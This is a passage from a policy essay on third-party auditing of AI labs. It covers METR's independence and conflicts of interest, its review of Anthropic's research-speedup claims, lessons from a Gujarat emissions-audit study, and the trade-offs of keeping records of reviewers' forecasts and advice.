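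Goodfire has a more obvious conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Personal ties can also compromise a reviewer. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

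METR has published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In its spring review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show this. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that the overall figure plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

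These examples count against the claim that METR suppresses all unwelcome findings, but they can't show whether it softened any. The false readings in Gujarat were discovered because someone else repeated the measurements. For AI, a second team with the same access could check a random sample of the first team's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", new ways to pay auditors, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer. The Gujarat experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so we can't tell from it which of these reforms matters most.

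The Gujarat study also did not test whether auditors exaggerate their own influence, since they were reporting on chimneys. Sealed forecasts address that risk more directly, provided reviewers publish the failures as well as the successes. More honest reports changed the plants' behavior but may not change labs' behavior, because Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, while METR can only publish its findings.

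### The costs of keeping a record

People who fear a leak, as Sutskever did when he used a disappearing email, may give less candid advice if they know someone is keeping a record. A director who expects lawyers to obtain the record might raise a serious objection by telephone, which would leave the most important conversation out of the record. Labs might also route discussions through their lawyers to keep them confidential. Recording only the plan, the request, the forecast and the outcome would reduce the problem, because people could still argue freely about the reasons.

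Plans and test results can also contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that attackers could use. A lab can publish a hash of these documents without revealing either, and a board committee or custodian can keep the full record until it is no longer sensitive. But each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal the record. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

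Recording a forecast for every suggestion would also take reviewers' time away from their research. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed already occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It would be more practical to record forecasts for a few important decisions, chosen before anyone knows which requests will succeed. A reviewer who discovers an urgent danger should give the warning first and write the record later that day, even though this weakens the evidence of influence.

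Recording how often a lab accepts a reviewer's advice can also distort the advice. A reviewer whose funding depends on that rate might ask only for things the lab is happy to do. Funders should therefore look at how much each request would have reduced risk. They may reasonably prefer a reviewer who secured one demanding safeguard in ten attempts to one who secured nine changes of wording.
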